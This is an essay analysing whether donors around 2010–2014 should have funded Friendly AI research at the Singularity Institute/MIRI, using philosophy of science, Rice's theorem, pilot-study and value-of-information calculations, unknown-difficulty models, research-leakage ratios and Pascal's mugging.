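The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made the supporters' argument about science in general. According to *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026), he thought that refusing to pursue an idea without some guarantee of performance was "putting the cart before the horse", because only the research can supply the guarantee. If he was right, demanding proof of feasibility first is incoherent. But his argument applies to every idea, including bad ones, so it doesn't help a donor choose between them.

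In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as true and requires evidence, from *pursuing* it, which means working on it. He held that scientists may reasonably pursue a theory that is less believable than its rivals, and that they should choose what to pursue by how fast a theory has been solving new problems, instead of by its total record. For example, John Dalton's atomic theory had serious difficulties when he proposed it, and the established theory of chemical affinities explained far more. But Dalton's theory implied that elements combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists a great deal to measure.

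A new programme has no rate of progress, so Laudan's rule gives the first person no reason to join. Fischer makes this objection and adds that past speed may not continue. A neglected line of research also makes no progress because nobody works on it. All of these problems applied to Friendly AI in 2010. The institute had existed for ten years and could show few solved problems, but for most of that time it had employed perhaps one or two theorists, so critics and supporters could disagree about whether its record was poor or it had done too little work to judge.

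Later philosophers looked for signs of promise in theories that had barely been tried. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed that a young theory should have "programmatic character", meaning a framework that tells researchers how to continue and how to deal with the theory's known defects. This differs from taskification only in degree, since they want a method for moving forward, while multifoliaterose wanted steps small enough to begin.

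Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, goes further in separating promise from evidence. His example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, and a respected study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren worked on the bacterial theory anyway and later won a Nobel prize for it. Fleisher argues that they were rational to do so before they had the evidence because they had *inquisitive reasons*, which are reasons to expect an inquiry to go well but not to think the theory true. One such reason is that a theory is testable. Most testable theories are false, so testability hardly makes a theory more likely to be true. But it is still a reason to work on the theory, since researchers learn something whatever the result.

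For a donor in 2010, the most useful of the philosophers' criteria is whether the research is likely to be informative whatever it finds, and the institute did badly on it. Marshall and Warren could look for bacteria in patients, and Marshall eventually drank a broth of them and became ill. A complete theory of Friendliness would have been informative, and so would a proof that no such theory exists, but a few years of work were unlikely to produce either. By contrast, Duerr and Fischer describe how physicists could say, before they found the Higgs boson in 2012, that collisions at the Large Hadron Collider would teach them a great deal whether the particle turned up or not.

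Jamie Shaw is more doubtful that anyone can predict which projects will succeed. He concludes from studies comparing reviewers' scores with later results that people can predict a proposal's success to some degree less than five years ahead, but not beyond that. He infers that choosing among projects with no deadline is a matter of taste, while funders can make reasoned choices about urgent research, such as a vaccine in a pandemic. Friendly AI doesn't fit comfortably into either group, because its supporters believed in a deadline but didn't know the date, and they expected the work to take much longer than five years. Fischer argues that a well-defined need, rather than a deadline, makes success easier to predict, because people can develop and check a solution in steps. If he is right, urgency alone did not make the institute's prospects easier to judge.

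Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher, had treated the whole matter as one of economy more than a century earlier. Hypotheses arrive in a flood and testing each one costs time, energy and money, so scientists should spend where they expect the best return. Fischer writes this as

$$PW(R) = EEG(R) - C(R),$$

where *PW* is the pursuit-worthiness of a research project *R*, *EEG* is its expected epistemic gain (the value of what researchers might learn, weighted by the probability of learning it), and *C* is the cost. Rune Nyrup develops the same idea in his doctoral thesis as a family of decision-theoretic models. Peirce's approach requires no proof of feasibility, and no minimum probability either. A cheap test of an unlikely hypothesis can come before an expensive test of a likely one. The formula does need gain and cost in the same units, and Fischer warns that people can seldom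 put precise numbers into it. It is still good for comparisons, and it brings out that a donor pays for what a project teaches as well as for what it builds.

In 1990 Philip Kitcher gave another argument for backing a long shot, which is that a community of researchers does better if they don't all work on the approach most likely to succeed. Suppose 99 people are working on approach A, which has a 60 per cent chance of success, and a hundredth would raise that to 60.1. The same person, working alone on approach B, would give it a 1 per cent chance. B only matters if A fails, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening, so working on B adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance that something succeeds, while joining A would add 0.1. The hundredth researcher should therefore choose B, even while believing that it will almost certainly fail. In *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*,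 Fleisher counts a better distribution of labour among the reasons that can make such a choice courageous instead of reckless.

Multifoliaterose made a similar point at the end of his exchange on readiness. He wrote that he and the questioner might not be able to settle their disagreement in a reasonable time, and that it wasn't a bad thing for people with different beliefs to fund different projects. One commenter roughly guessed that the world was then spending $1 million to $2 million a year on Friendly AI, and at least a thousand times as much on work that might lead to brain emulation. Kitcher's argument is strongest when spending is this uneven. But it fails if the first researcher on B leaves its chance of success at zero, and multifoliaterose thought this was very nearly true of Friendliness without a taskification.

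### Is Friendliness undecidable?

If a theory of Friendly AI is impossible in principle, there is no point in paying anyone to look for it. One argument that it is impossible relies on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that concerns what a program computes rather than how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Rice proved that no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether it has such a property. Friendliness seems to be one of these properties, so according to this argument, nobody can ever verify that an AI is Friendly.

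Rice's proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose somebody had a perfect Friendliness checker and one Friendly program, *G*. For any program *M*, they could write a new program that runs *M*, ignores its output, and then behaves exactly like *G*. If *M* halts, the new program is Friendly. If *M* runs forever, the new program never does anything for anybody, so it is not Friendly. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether *M* halts. Since no algorithm can do that for every *M*, the perfect checker cannot exist.

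The theorem is about a checker that must handle *every* program, so people can still prove things about a program they choose. No algorithm can decide halting in general, yet any programmer can see that a program that only prints one word will halt. Programmers can also use a restricted language in which every loop has a fixed limit, so that everything they write halts. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. They did this by designing the kernel and the proof together.

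An engineer who wants a Friendly AI needs a checker that never approves a bad program, though it may reject some good ones or answer "don't know". Rice's theorem permits such a checker. One that rejects everything would qualify but be useless, so the practical question is whether a checker can approve any program clever enough to be worth having. When rewriting its own code, the AI would also have to limit itself to successors that pass the check.

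Rice's theorem therefore doesn't show that Friendliness is impossible, but it gives no reassurance either. The Sydney team had a specification to check the kernel against, while the institute had none for what is good for humans. A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong. Neither this difficulty nor the question of whether human researchers could finish such a design has anything to do with undecidability.

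### Paying for a pilot

Suppose a full research programme costs 100 units of money and produces something worth 1,000 if the theory is feasible and nothing if it isn't. "Feasible" here means that this programme, with its people and its budget, would succeed. A donor puts the probability of that at 5 per cent. (Where such a number might come from is a separate problem.) Funding the programme outright is worth

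$$0.05 \times 1000 - 100 = -50,$$

so the donor should refuse. The break-even probability is 10 per cent.

Now suppose a pilot study costs 1 unit. If the programme is feasible, the pilot gives a promising result 60 per cent of the time. If it isn't, the pilot still gives a promising result 10 per cent of the time. The total probability of a promising result is therefore 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125. Feasible programmes account for 0.03 of that, so a promising result raises the chance of feasibility from 5 per cent to 0.03/0.125, or 24 per cent.

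| Result of the pilot | How likely | Chance that the programme is feasible | Value of then funding it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 12.5% | 24% | +140 |
| Discouraging | 87.5% | 2.3% | −77 |

The donor funds the programme if the pilot's result is promising and stops if it is discouraging. This plan is worth 0.125 × 140 − 1 = +16.5, even though the programme still has a 5 per cent chance of being feasible and seven pilots out of eight will be discouraging. Funding the programme without a pilot would still be a bad bet. Economists call the improvement that the pilot brings the *value of information*. Here it is 17.5 before subtracting the pilot's cost, so the donor should be willing to spend up to that much on one.

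This is the best reply to the demand that researchers show feasibility first. Funders can reasonably make that demand for the 100 units but not for the 1. The institute's own estimates for building a Friendly AI and for writing up its open problems differ by roughly the same ratio.

The result depends heavily on how well the pilot discriminates. Write *s* for the chance of a promising result when the programme is feasible and *f* for the chance of a false alarm. If the donor funds the full programme after every promising result, the plan is worth

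$$45s - 95f - 1.$$

With *s* at 60 per cent, the value falls to zero when *f* reaches about 27 per cent. False alarms matter so much because they can occur only if the programme is infeasible, which the donor starts out thinking is almost certain.

Slow progress undermines the case for a pilot just as much. A deep problem that takes thirty years to solve may yield almost nothing in the first three, and so would an impossible one. If a feasible programme would look promising after a short pilot only 12 per cent of the time, and an infeasible one 10 per cent, a promising result raises the probability of feasibility only from 5 to about 6 per cent, which is still below break-even. The donor would refuse to fund the programme whatever the pilot found, so the unit spent on the pilot would be wasted.

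Donors also have to be willing to stop after a discouraging result. Continuing loses 77 on average, and doing so about a quarter of the time would cancel the plan's whole gain. Stopping is hard once there is a staff, a building and a circle of friends. With these numbers, it is still just worth paying a second, independent team to run another pilot, but not a third team. The second team needs different training and different favourite ideas, or it may fail for the same reason as the first.

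People around the institute did consider something like a pilot. In a later LessWrong thread, one regular asked whether readers would give $100 or more to a group of fewer than five people that would work mainly on how feasible and difficult Friendly AI was and publish summaries along the way. Yudkowsky asked whether the money would buy a Friendly AI, a theory for building one, or an analysis of whether it was feasible. The regular replied that it would mostly buy the analysis, along with some of the theory, which the analysis would need. The idea was tentative, and its proposer later put the chance of helping to build such an organization at about 3 per cent. The conversation soon turned into an argument about who had misread whom.

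In the same thread, another participant reported that the institute had recently tried to recruit an in-house team for preliminary research. The team never formed because the people the institute approached declined for various reasons. A donor could learn very little about Friendliness from this, and it was at most weak evidence about whether the institute could attract researchers.

By October 2013, mapping the problem had become MIRI's official strategy. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky describing it as gathering people who could map all the theoretical problems "between here and there" and finding the money to fund them. He next planned to describe a batch of open problems as quickly as possible. MIRI later published a technical agenda. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, quotes the agenda's claim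 that useful theoretical research "can be done today".

That answered the complaint that there was nothing to start on, but it was a weak test of feasibility. Capable mathematicians can find problems to start on for almost any goal, including an unreachable one, so *f* in the formula is high. A more informative pilot would have tested the step most likely to fail. In the decision-theory plan from the 2010 comments, that was the second stage, extracting from an actual person a definite account of what that person wants. Researchers could have made steady progress on the first stage for years without learning whether the second was possible.

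## How can an unknown chance of success be put into a funding decision?

The pilot calculation started from a 5 per cent chance of feasibility, which was an arbitrary figure, and a real donor has to get one from somewhere. In the August 2010 thread, the anonymous commenter who shared Legg's doubts avoided part of the problem by comparing two routes to safe AI, since a comparison needs only a rough idea of which has the better odds. Let *W* mean that "we", the well-meaning people, win the race to build an AI strong enough to protect humanity from any later one. Let *G* mean that people can use this AI to achieve a good outcome. *F* is the route of formalizing Friendliness, and *O* is a promising other route. The commenter asked which of these products is larger:

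$$P(G\mid W,F)\,P(W\mid F)\quad\text{or}\quad P(G\mid W,O)\,P(W\mid O).$$

The commenter thought that *P(W | F)* was many orders of magnitude smaller than *P(W | O)*, and that *P(G | W, O)* was more than 1 per cent. Suppose that people on the formal route win the race one time in 10,000, and that things then go well 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that people on the other route win 10 per cent of the time, and that things then go well only 1 per cent of the time. The chance of winning and having things go well is 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 on the formal route and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on the other, which is about 11 times higher.

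The commenter expected the institute to reply that *P(G | W, O)* is tiny. With these numbers, it would have to be below 0.0009 for the formal route to score higher, so a defender of that route needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that an AI built without the theory ends in disaster, whatever safeguards its makers use. The 0.9 chance of a good outcome with the theory hardly matters by comparison. One participant understood Vladimir Nesov to mean that a formal theory need only give better than even odds of a good outcome, and replacing 0.9 with 0.5 would cut the formal route's score by less than half.

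The inequality counts the theory's benefit only if its authors also win the race, but another team might win and use it. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the theory is ready in time and a 10 per cent chance that another team then wins with it, with the same 90 per cent chance of a good outcome, this adds 0.0009 to the formal route and brings it almost level with its rival. Other teams can also borrow ideas from the rival route, so a fair comparison needs an extra term on each side.

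A donor also pays for only part of a route. If the rival route already has thousands of researchers and the formal one has a handful, an extra $1 million will probably make a much larger proportional difference to the formal one. Even if the money raises the chance of winning by the same one in 100,000 on either route, it is worth 0.9 × 0.00001 on the formal route and 0.01 × 0.00001 on the other, so it does 90 times as much good on the formal route, which scored worse.

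In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin (2023) define the marginal value of grant money as the expected value with the grant minus the expected value without it. Following the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, they also split the chance of success into the chance that the result is possible and the chance that the proposed method would achieve it if so. For Friendly AI, these are the chance that a theory exists and the chance that the institute would find it if it does.

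In 2011 it was particularly hard to tell how much another gift to the institute would advance the theory. The staff told GiveWell (2011) that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though Vassar's proposed expert panel on subjects such as diet did need money. A donor could have estimated the value of a theory of Friendliness correctly and still misjudged what another gift would fund.

### Putting the cost on a logarithmic scale

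In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a way to estimate the chance of solving a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* lists nuclear fusion, machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values as examples. The last of these is much of what the institute wanted to do.

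Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, the amount researchers must spend to solve it, and that spending less solves none of it. We don't know *D* even to the nearest power of ten. His rough test for this is whether any tenfold range of costs has more than a 30 per cent chance of containing *D*. If none does, he treats every doubling of the cost as equally likely to contain *D*, so *D* is as likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion.

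In mathematical terms, the logarithm of *D* has a uniform distribution between ln *x* and ln *y*, where *x* is the least the solution could cost and *y* is the most. The chance that researchers succeed by the time they have spent *z* is the fraction of that interval they have covered:

$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln z - \ln x}{\ln y - \ln x} = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

Differentiating with respect to *z* gives the chance that the next dollar solves the problem, as seen before any work starts:

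$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}.$$

Because *z* is in the denominator, a dollar's chance of success is inversely proportional to past spending. A dollar spent after $100 million has a tenth of the chance of one spent after $10 million. Once researchers have spent *z* and failed, they know that *D* is greater than *z*, so *y/z* replaces *y/x* in the formula. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed a different curve, the Pareto distribution, for the difficulty of building AGI. It has no upper limit on cost, but it also makes the chance per dollar proportional to 1/*z*.

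All of this assumes that a solution exists. One reader asked how long Cotton-Barratt would expect to practise a levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that if a task has probability *p* of being possible, working on it is worth *p* times what it would be worth if it were certainly possible. This *p* has to come down as attempts fail, since an impossible problem always produces failure. If *p* is the probability before anyone starts, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a further sum *m* solves the problem after *z* has failed:

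$$\frac{p\,\ln\frac{z+m}{z}}{\ln\frac{y}{x} - p\,\ln\frac{z}{x}}.$$

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the problem of Friendliness is solvable and that, if it is, a solution would cost between $1 million and $10 billion. The donor gives each of the four tenfold steps in that range a 25 per cent chance of containing the actual cost, so the estimate passes Cotton-Barratt's test. Researchers have already spent $5 million without success. If the problem were solvable, they would have had a 17 per cent chance of solving it by now, so their failure lowers the chance that it is solvable only from 10 to 8.4 per cent. Spending another $1 million has about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing a solution.

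At those odds, the $1 million donation breaks even if a solution is worth roughly $500 million. The donor in the earlier example, who valued a theory at $50 million, should therefore keep the money. This conclusion depends on the assumptions used.

| Change to the example | Chance that the next $1 million solves the problem |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.20% |
| 1% chance that it is solvable | 0.02% |
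| 50% chance that it is solvable | 1.1% |
| Costs $100 million at most | 0.41% |
| Costs $1 trillion at most | 0.13% |
| Costs $100 million at least | 0 |
| $50 million already spent | 0.02% |

Making the highest possible cost a hundred times larger lowers the cost-effectiveness estimate by only a third, because that cost is inside a logarithm. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) finds this reassuring, since the amount of work remaining is usually the hardest thing to guess. But the chance that the problem is solvable is outside the logarithm, so a donor who puts it at 0.01 per cent instead of 10 per cent gets an estimate about a thousand times smaller. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about perpetual motion machines. For Friendly AI, the chance that the problem was solvable was one of the most disputed questions.

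The $5 million is also on the high side. At the institute's 2011 rate of spending, with a third going to theory, it would have paid for about thirty years of theoretical work. If researchers had spent only $1 million, the next million would have a 0.75 per cent chance of success. The institute's supporters could therefore fairly point out that this model makes a small, neglected field look like a good buy.

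### When there is no plan of attack

The lowest possible cost of solving the problem matters more than the highest. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) calls the logarithmic model an "ignorance prior", to be dropped once you know something about the problem. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million was obviously not going to vaccinate billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Similarly, a donor who thinks a theory of Friendliness first needs decades of new mathematics should not expect the next $1 million to finish it.

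The post argues that solvable problems differ less in difficulty than people suppose. If each doubling of resources normally has a 10 per cent chance of success, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the money, to reach the same 10 per cent. The post argues that most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. In the worked example, the next doubling has a 0.8 per cent chance, slightly below the post's lower limit of 1 per cent, because the donor thinks the problem is probably impossible.

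The post makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack. It quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said that his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Multifoliaterose made a very similar complaint about Friendliness, that nobody had broken it into tasks. One commenter noted that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had said the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Another pointed out that neglect can be a bad sign, because people tend to leave a problem alone when they can't see how to begin. In that case, the small *z* that makes the next dollar look valuable is partly a result of the small *p*.

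Some evidence supports logarithmic returns across whole fields of research. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed much the same pattern. Returns may be better in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, so a field with four times as many people had twice as many first-rate ones.

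This kind of evidence comes from counting discoveries that are each useful on their own. *Against neglectedness* suggests that Friendly AI may be different, because progress may do little good until researchers have combined all the results. Cotton-Barratt also warns that nearly all the difficulty may lie in a single sub-question, in which case answering the others would bring a solution hardly any closer.

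Failure is also hard to interpret because the team may have had a bad idea, whereas the calculation above counts all of the failed $5 million against the problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who doesn't know whether the problem or the approach is at fault and has to divide a limited budget between finding new approaches and pursuing the ones already found. For a donor in 2010, a decade without a theory was probably stronger evidence against the institute's approach than against Friendliness being achievable, since so few other people had tried.

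### What if other people keep spending?

The 0.2 per cent is the chance that the next million solves the problem. The chance that it produces a solution that would not otherwise have been found is smaller, because later donors might have paid for the same work.

For many inventions, this means that an extra dollar brings the benefit forward. If the world will be spending *R* dollars a year when it finds the solution, an extra dollar today moves that date forward by 1/*R* years. Cotton-Barratt combines this with the logarithmic model to get a rough formula for the benefit of an extra dollar:

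$$\frac{pB}{R\,\ln(y/z)},$$

where *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is now current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. For fusion he guesses a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, spending of $5 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. This gives $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

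The formula suits fusion because a reactor is worth having whenever it comes. A theory of Friendly AI that came after the first AGI might be worth nothing. For a problem with a deadline, a forum writer, finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, works out the chance that extra money is decisive. If everyone else will have spent *z*₀ by the deadline and your gift raises the total to *z*₁, it is

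$$\frac{\ln(z_1/z_0)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

Suppose other people will spend a further $45 million before the first AGI, so that the donor's $1 million raises the final total from $50 million to $51 million. Allowing for the 10 per cent chance that the problem is solvable and for the $5 million already spent without success, the gift has a 0.02 per cent chance of being decisive. This is about a ninth of the earlier figure, because in most of the cases where the next million would solve the problem, later funding would have solved it in time anyway.

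A single best guess at the difficulty can hide this completely. A donor who was certain that the theory would cost $50.5 million would conclude that the gift determines whether it succeeds. finm thinks people working on AI sometimes lean towards this mistake, and recommends a "moderate fatalism" instead, which means accepting that you will probably not make the difference but contributing anyway if the small change in the odds is worth the price.

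The spread of a donor's beliefs about the chance of success can matter even when the average stays the same. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which is about humanity's long-term prospects rather than a research programme, compares two campaigns for a bill in a city council. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, but you don't know what the mayor decided. You might give the bill even odds in both cases, but lobbying is far more likely to change the outcome in the first.

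Forethought assumes that a unit of effort always changes the odds by the same proportion, so its effect on a probability *q* is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). This is 0.25 when *q* is one half. If *q* is either 1 per cent or 99 per cent and you don't know which, it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. No donation can change whether a theory of Friendliness exists, so a donor whose doubts are mostly about that is closer to the case of the council that follows its mayor. Money can still help find a theory if there is one, but the donor's 10 per cent estimate doesn't mean that a little more effort is likely to change the outcome.

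### Research that speeds up the wrong AI

The calculations so far leave out the harm that a gift might do by helping somebody build an unfriendly AI. Gooen and Shovelain (2015) include this harm in a simple model in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. They suppose that the world needs some amount of further research to build an AGI, *G*<sub>remaining</sub>, and some amount to make one Friendly, *F*<sub>remaining</sub>. The resulting AI is Friendly if people finish the Friendliness research before the AGI research, and unfriendly otherwise.

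The *friendliness ratio* is *F*<sub>remaining</sub> divided by *G*<sub>remaining</sub>. A project's *leakage ratio* is the amount of AGI research it produces for each unit of Friendliness research. By Gooen and Shovelain's test, a project does more good than harm if

$$\frac{G_{\text{project}}}{F_{\text{project}}} < \frac{G_{\text{remaining}}}{F_{\text{remaining}}}.$$

In their example, 2,000 units of Friendliness research and 200 units of AGI research remain to be done, so the friendliness ratio is 10 and a project's leakage ratio can be at most 0.1. A mathematics paper that produces 11 units of Friendliness research for each unit of AGI research has a leakage ratio of 0.09 and passes. If it produces exactly 11 units and 1 unit, 1,989 and 199 units remain, and the friendliness ratio falls slightly, to 9.995. A rat simulation that produces only 6 units of Friendliness research for each unit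 of AGI research has a leakage ratio of 0.17 and fails. It leaves 1,994 and 199 units, which raises the friendliness ratio to 10.02, so by this test it makes matters worse even though it produces real safety research.

Gooen and Shovelain then ask what a group would have to do to make sure that the Friendliness research finishes first. Let *f* be the friendliness ratio and *l* the group's leakage ratio, and suppose nobody else does much work on Friendliness. Each year, the group must produce at least

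$$\frac{f}{1 - f\,l}$$

times as much research as the whole outside world produces on AGI. With *f* at 10 and no leakage, that is ten times the world's output. A leakage ratio of 0.05 doubles it to twenty times. They call these numbers "a bit depressing", though they point out that leakage counts only if it reaches the people who end up building the AGI, so groups could share risky results privately.

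The test is stricter than it needs to be when Friendliness research is behind AGI research. Suppose the outside world produces 20 units of AGI research a year and 50 units of Friendliness research, and that AGI is ten years away and the theory forty. The rat simulation brings AGI forward by about two and a half weeks and the theory by about six. This narrows the gap, but the simulation still fails the test. Comparing leakage with the remaining work gives the same result as comparing dates only if both kinds of research are on course to finish together.

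The friendliness ratio is also unknown. A commenter called jessicat described the sort of research MIRI did as a way to reduce Friendliness to an AGI problem, which ordinary progress on AGI would then solve. She thought the reduction would probably take less work than AGI itself, and that 20 very capable mathematician-philosophers might conceivably manage it in 20 years. If only 100 units of Friendliness research remained against 200 of AGI research, a project could leak two units of AGI research for every unit of Friendliness research and still pass. Gooen and Shovelain replied that their model would accommodate this, since they had not tried to estimate how much work was left.

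Even rough estimates of leakage matter when the chance of success is so low. In the example with a deadline, the donor's million had a 0.02 per cent chance of being decisive. If it also had a 0.03 per cent chance of causing an equally large disaster by speeding up the wrong project, the donor should not give it, even if the money had no other use.

### When informed people differ a thousandfold

In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, Wei Dai (2012), a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, found little agreement among the critics' recommendations. Some wanted the institute to work on computer security or better laws. Others favoured copying minds into software, raising human intelligence, building AI that doesn't act on its own, or trusting mainstream AGI researchers, and some thought people should stop worrying and do something more ordinary.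 Dai himself had recommended raising human intelligence and copying minds into software, but had noticed that he tended to be optimistic about a technology until he learned the details. He concluded that he couldn't trust any of the critics, including himself, and he didn't think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better.

A reader replied that this was no defence of the institute, because good critics can agree that a plan is bad and still disagree about what to do instead. If there are 10,000 possible research topics, and three critics each have a shortlist of ten that includes the right one, together they endorse at most 28 topics. They will almost certainly all reject any particular wrong topic. But if each critic picks one topic at random from their own shortlist, the chance that all three pick the right one is only one in a thousand.

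Dai answered that he wasn't trying to vindicate the institute. He worried that people's answers were so noisy that they were almost useless. People disagreed even about whether a given approach was better than doing nothing, so donors couldn't simply fund the most popular few approaches. Averaging the answers wouldn't help much either, because much of the noise probably came from shared biases that don't cancel out, and anyone who tried to correct for them would be biased too.

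Averaging has another problem when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose three informed people put the chance that a $500,000 gift succeeds at 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.001 per cent. The ordinary average is 3.4 per cent, and the geometric average (the cube root of their product) is 0.1 per cent. If the threshold for giving is 1 per cent, as it was for the donor whose money would otherwise sit in the bank, the donor would give based on the ordinary average but not the geometric one. A donor who thinks each adviser is equally likely to have the correct odds should use the ordinary average. But 99 per cent of that average comes from the highest estimate, which may well be from the person asking for the money.

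It can be more useful to run the calculation backwards and ask how likely success would have to be. In the logarithmic example without other funders or leakage, suppose a solution is worth $5 billion. The next million then breaks even if the donor gives the problem about a 1 per cent chance of being solvable. Someone who says 10 per cent and someone who says 50 can both give without settling their disagreement, while someone who says 0.1 per cent should not. If a solution is worth only $50 million, the donor has to be 86 per cent sure that the problem is solvable, and all three should probably refuse. (Much larger values push the threshold close to zero, which brings difficulties of its own.)

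This works only for people who think the research does more good than harm if it fails to produce a theory, and Dai was right that many didn't. Still, some critics gave the research lower odds than its supporters did but didn't object to it. One commenter under Dai's post didn't think Friendly AI would work, but was "not at all unhappy that someone is working on it", because the commenter might be wrong or the work might help with something else.

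## Is a tiny chance of success enough when the stakes are enormous?

Many of the institute's supporters argued to Karnofsky that almost any odds justify a gift if success would be worth enough. He described their argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), where he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. They told him that even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was so important that it would be a good investment "even at a tiny probability of success".

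Anyone who argues that a tiny chance of success is enough concedes most of what the critics had said. If the argument is sound, it hardly matters whether anyone has divided the problem into tasks or whether the institute has the right team, so long as its chance of success is above zero.

### How many lives are at stake?

The argument relies on a very large estimate of what is at stake, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Galaxies last for billions of years, so enormous numbers of people could live around other stars, and each year of delay in settling them loses some of those possible lives. But people could realistically bring settlement forward by only years or decades, while extinction would lose everything. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

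He later gave a lower figure, which assumes that people never leave Earth. If a billion people at a time can live here for another billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

Nick Beckstead turned this into a general thesis in his 2013 doctoral dissertation at Rutgers. He argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the path our descendants follow over the next millions, billions and trillions of years. Preventing extinction is one way to improve that path, but a lasting change in people's values might be another, and it might be easier. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser applied the thesis to the institute's work. He compared humanity's situation to launching a probe towards solar systems that will soon be out of reach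 for ever. Nothing that people do on Earth can affect those systems unless it changes what is in the probe, and he thought superintelligent AI would be the probe. Beckstead suggested a way to set out the argument, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. The future of humanity is, roughly, all that matters.
2. That future depends on how machine intelligence develops far more than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better.
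4. Friendly AI research is the most promising project of that kind.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought the fourth step was the most dubious and the least explored. The huge numbers support only the first step. In a short 2014 profile, MIRI called the research tractable, urgent and uncrowded. It was certainly uncrowded, with perhaps fewer than five people in the world working on it full time. The evidence that it was tractable was much weaker, namely that MIRI had open problems to work on and was making conceptual progress.

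The "even a chance" argument is meant to work without the fourth step, but a donor still has to choose where to give. Karnofsky pointed out that donors who care about human extinction could put their money in a fund and wait for a better organization. The stakes are just as high for that option.

### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky invented a puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. In it, a stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you decide by multiplying the number of victims by the probability that the threat is real, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look like the better choice.

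Bigger threats are less believable, but perhaps not by enough to offset their size. The usual example is 3^^^3, a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. Some theories of evidence, such as Solomonoff induction, assign each hypothesis a starting probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can produce 3^^^3, so putting that number in a threat makes the threat unimaginably larger but only slightly less probable.

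Yudkowsky thought paying the mugger was a mistake, and the puzzle is to explain why. Karnofsky considered the "even a chance" argument a form of the same mistake. The cases differ because the mugger offers no evidence, while the institute had published some reasons. But a donor who gives on the grounds that those reasons don't need to be good is treating the institute like the mugger.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

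Karnofsky had set out his answer a year earlier in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He begins with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment lowers the first restaurant's average to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

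A donor can do something similar with an estimate of how much good a charity does. The donor begins with a *prior*, a view of how much good such options usually do, with mean μ<sub>0</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>0</sub>. The charity's estimate is *X*, with a standard error of σ<sub>e</sub>. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the donor should expect the charity to achieve

$$\frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + X/\sigma_e^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_e^2}.$$

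This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the less certain one counts for less. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

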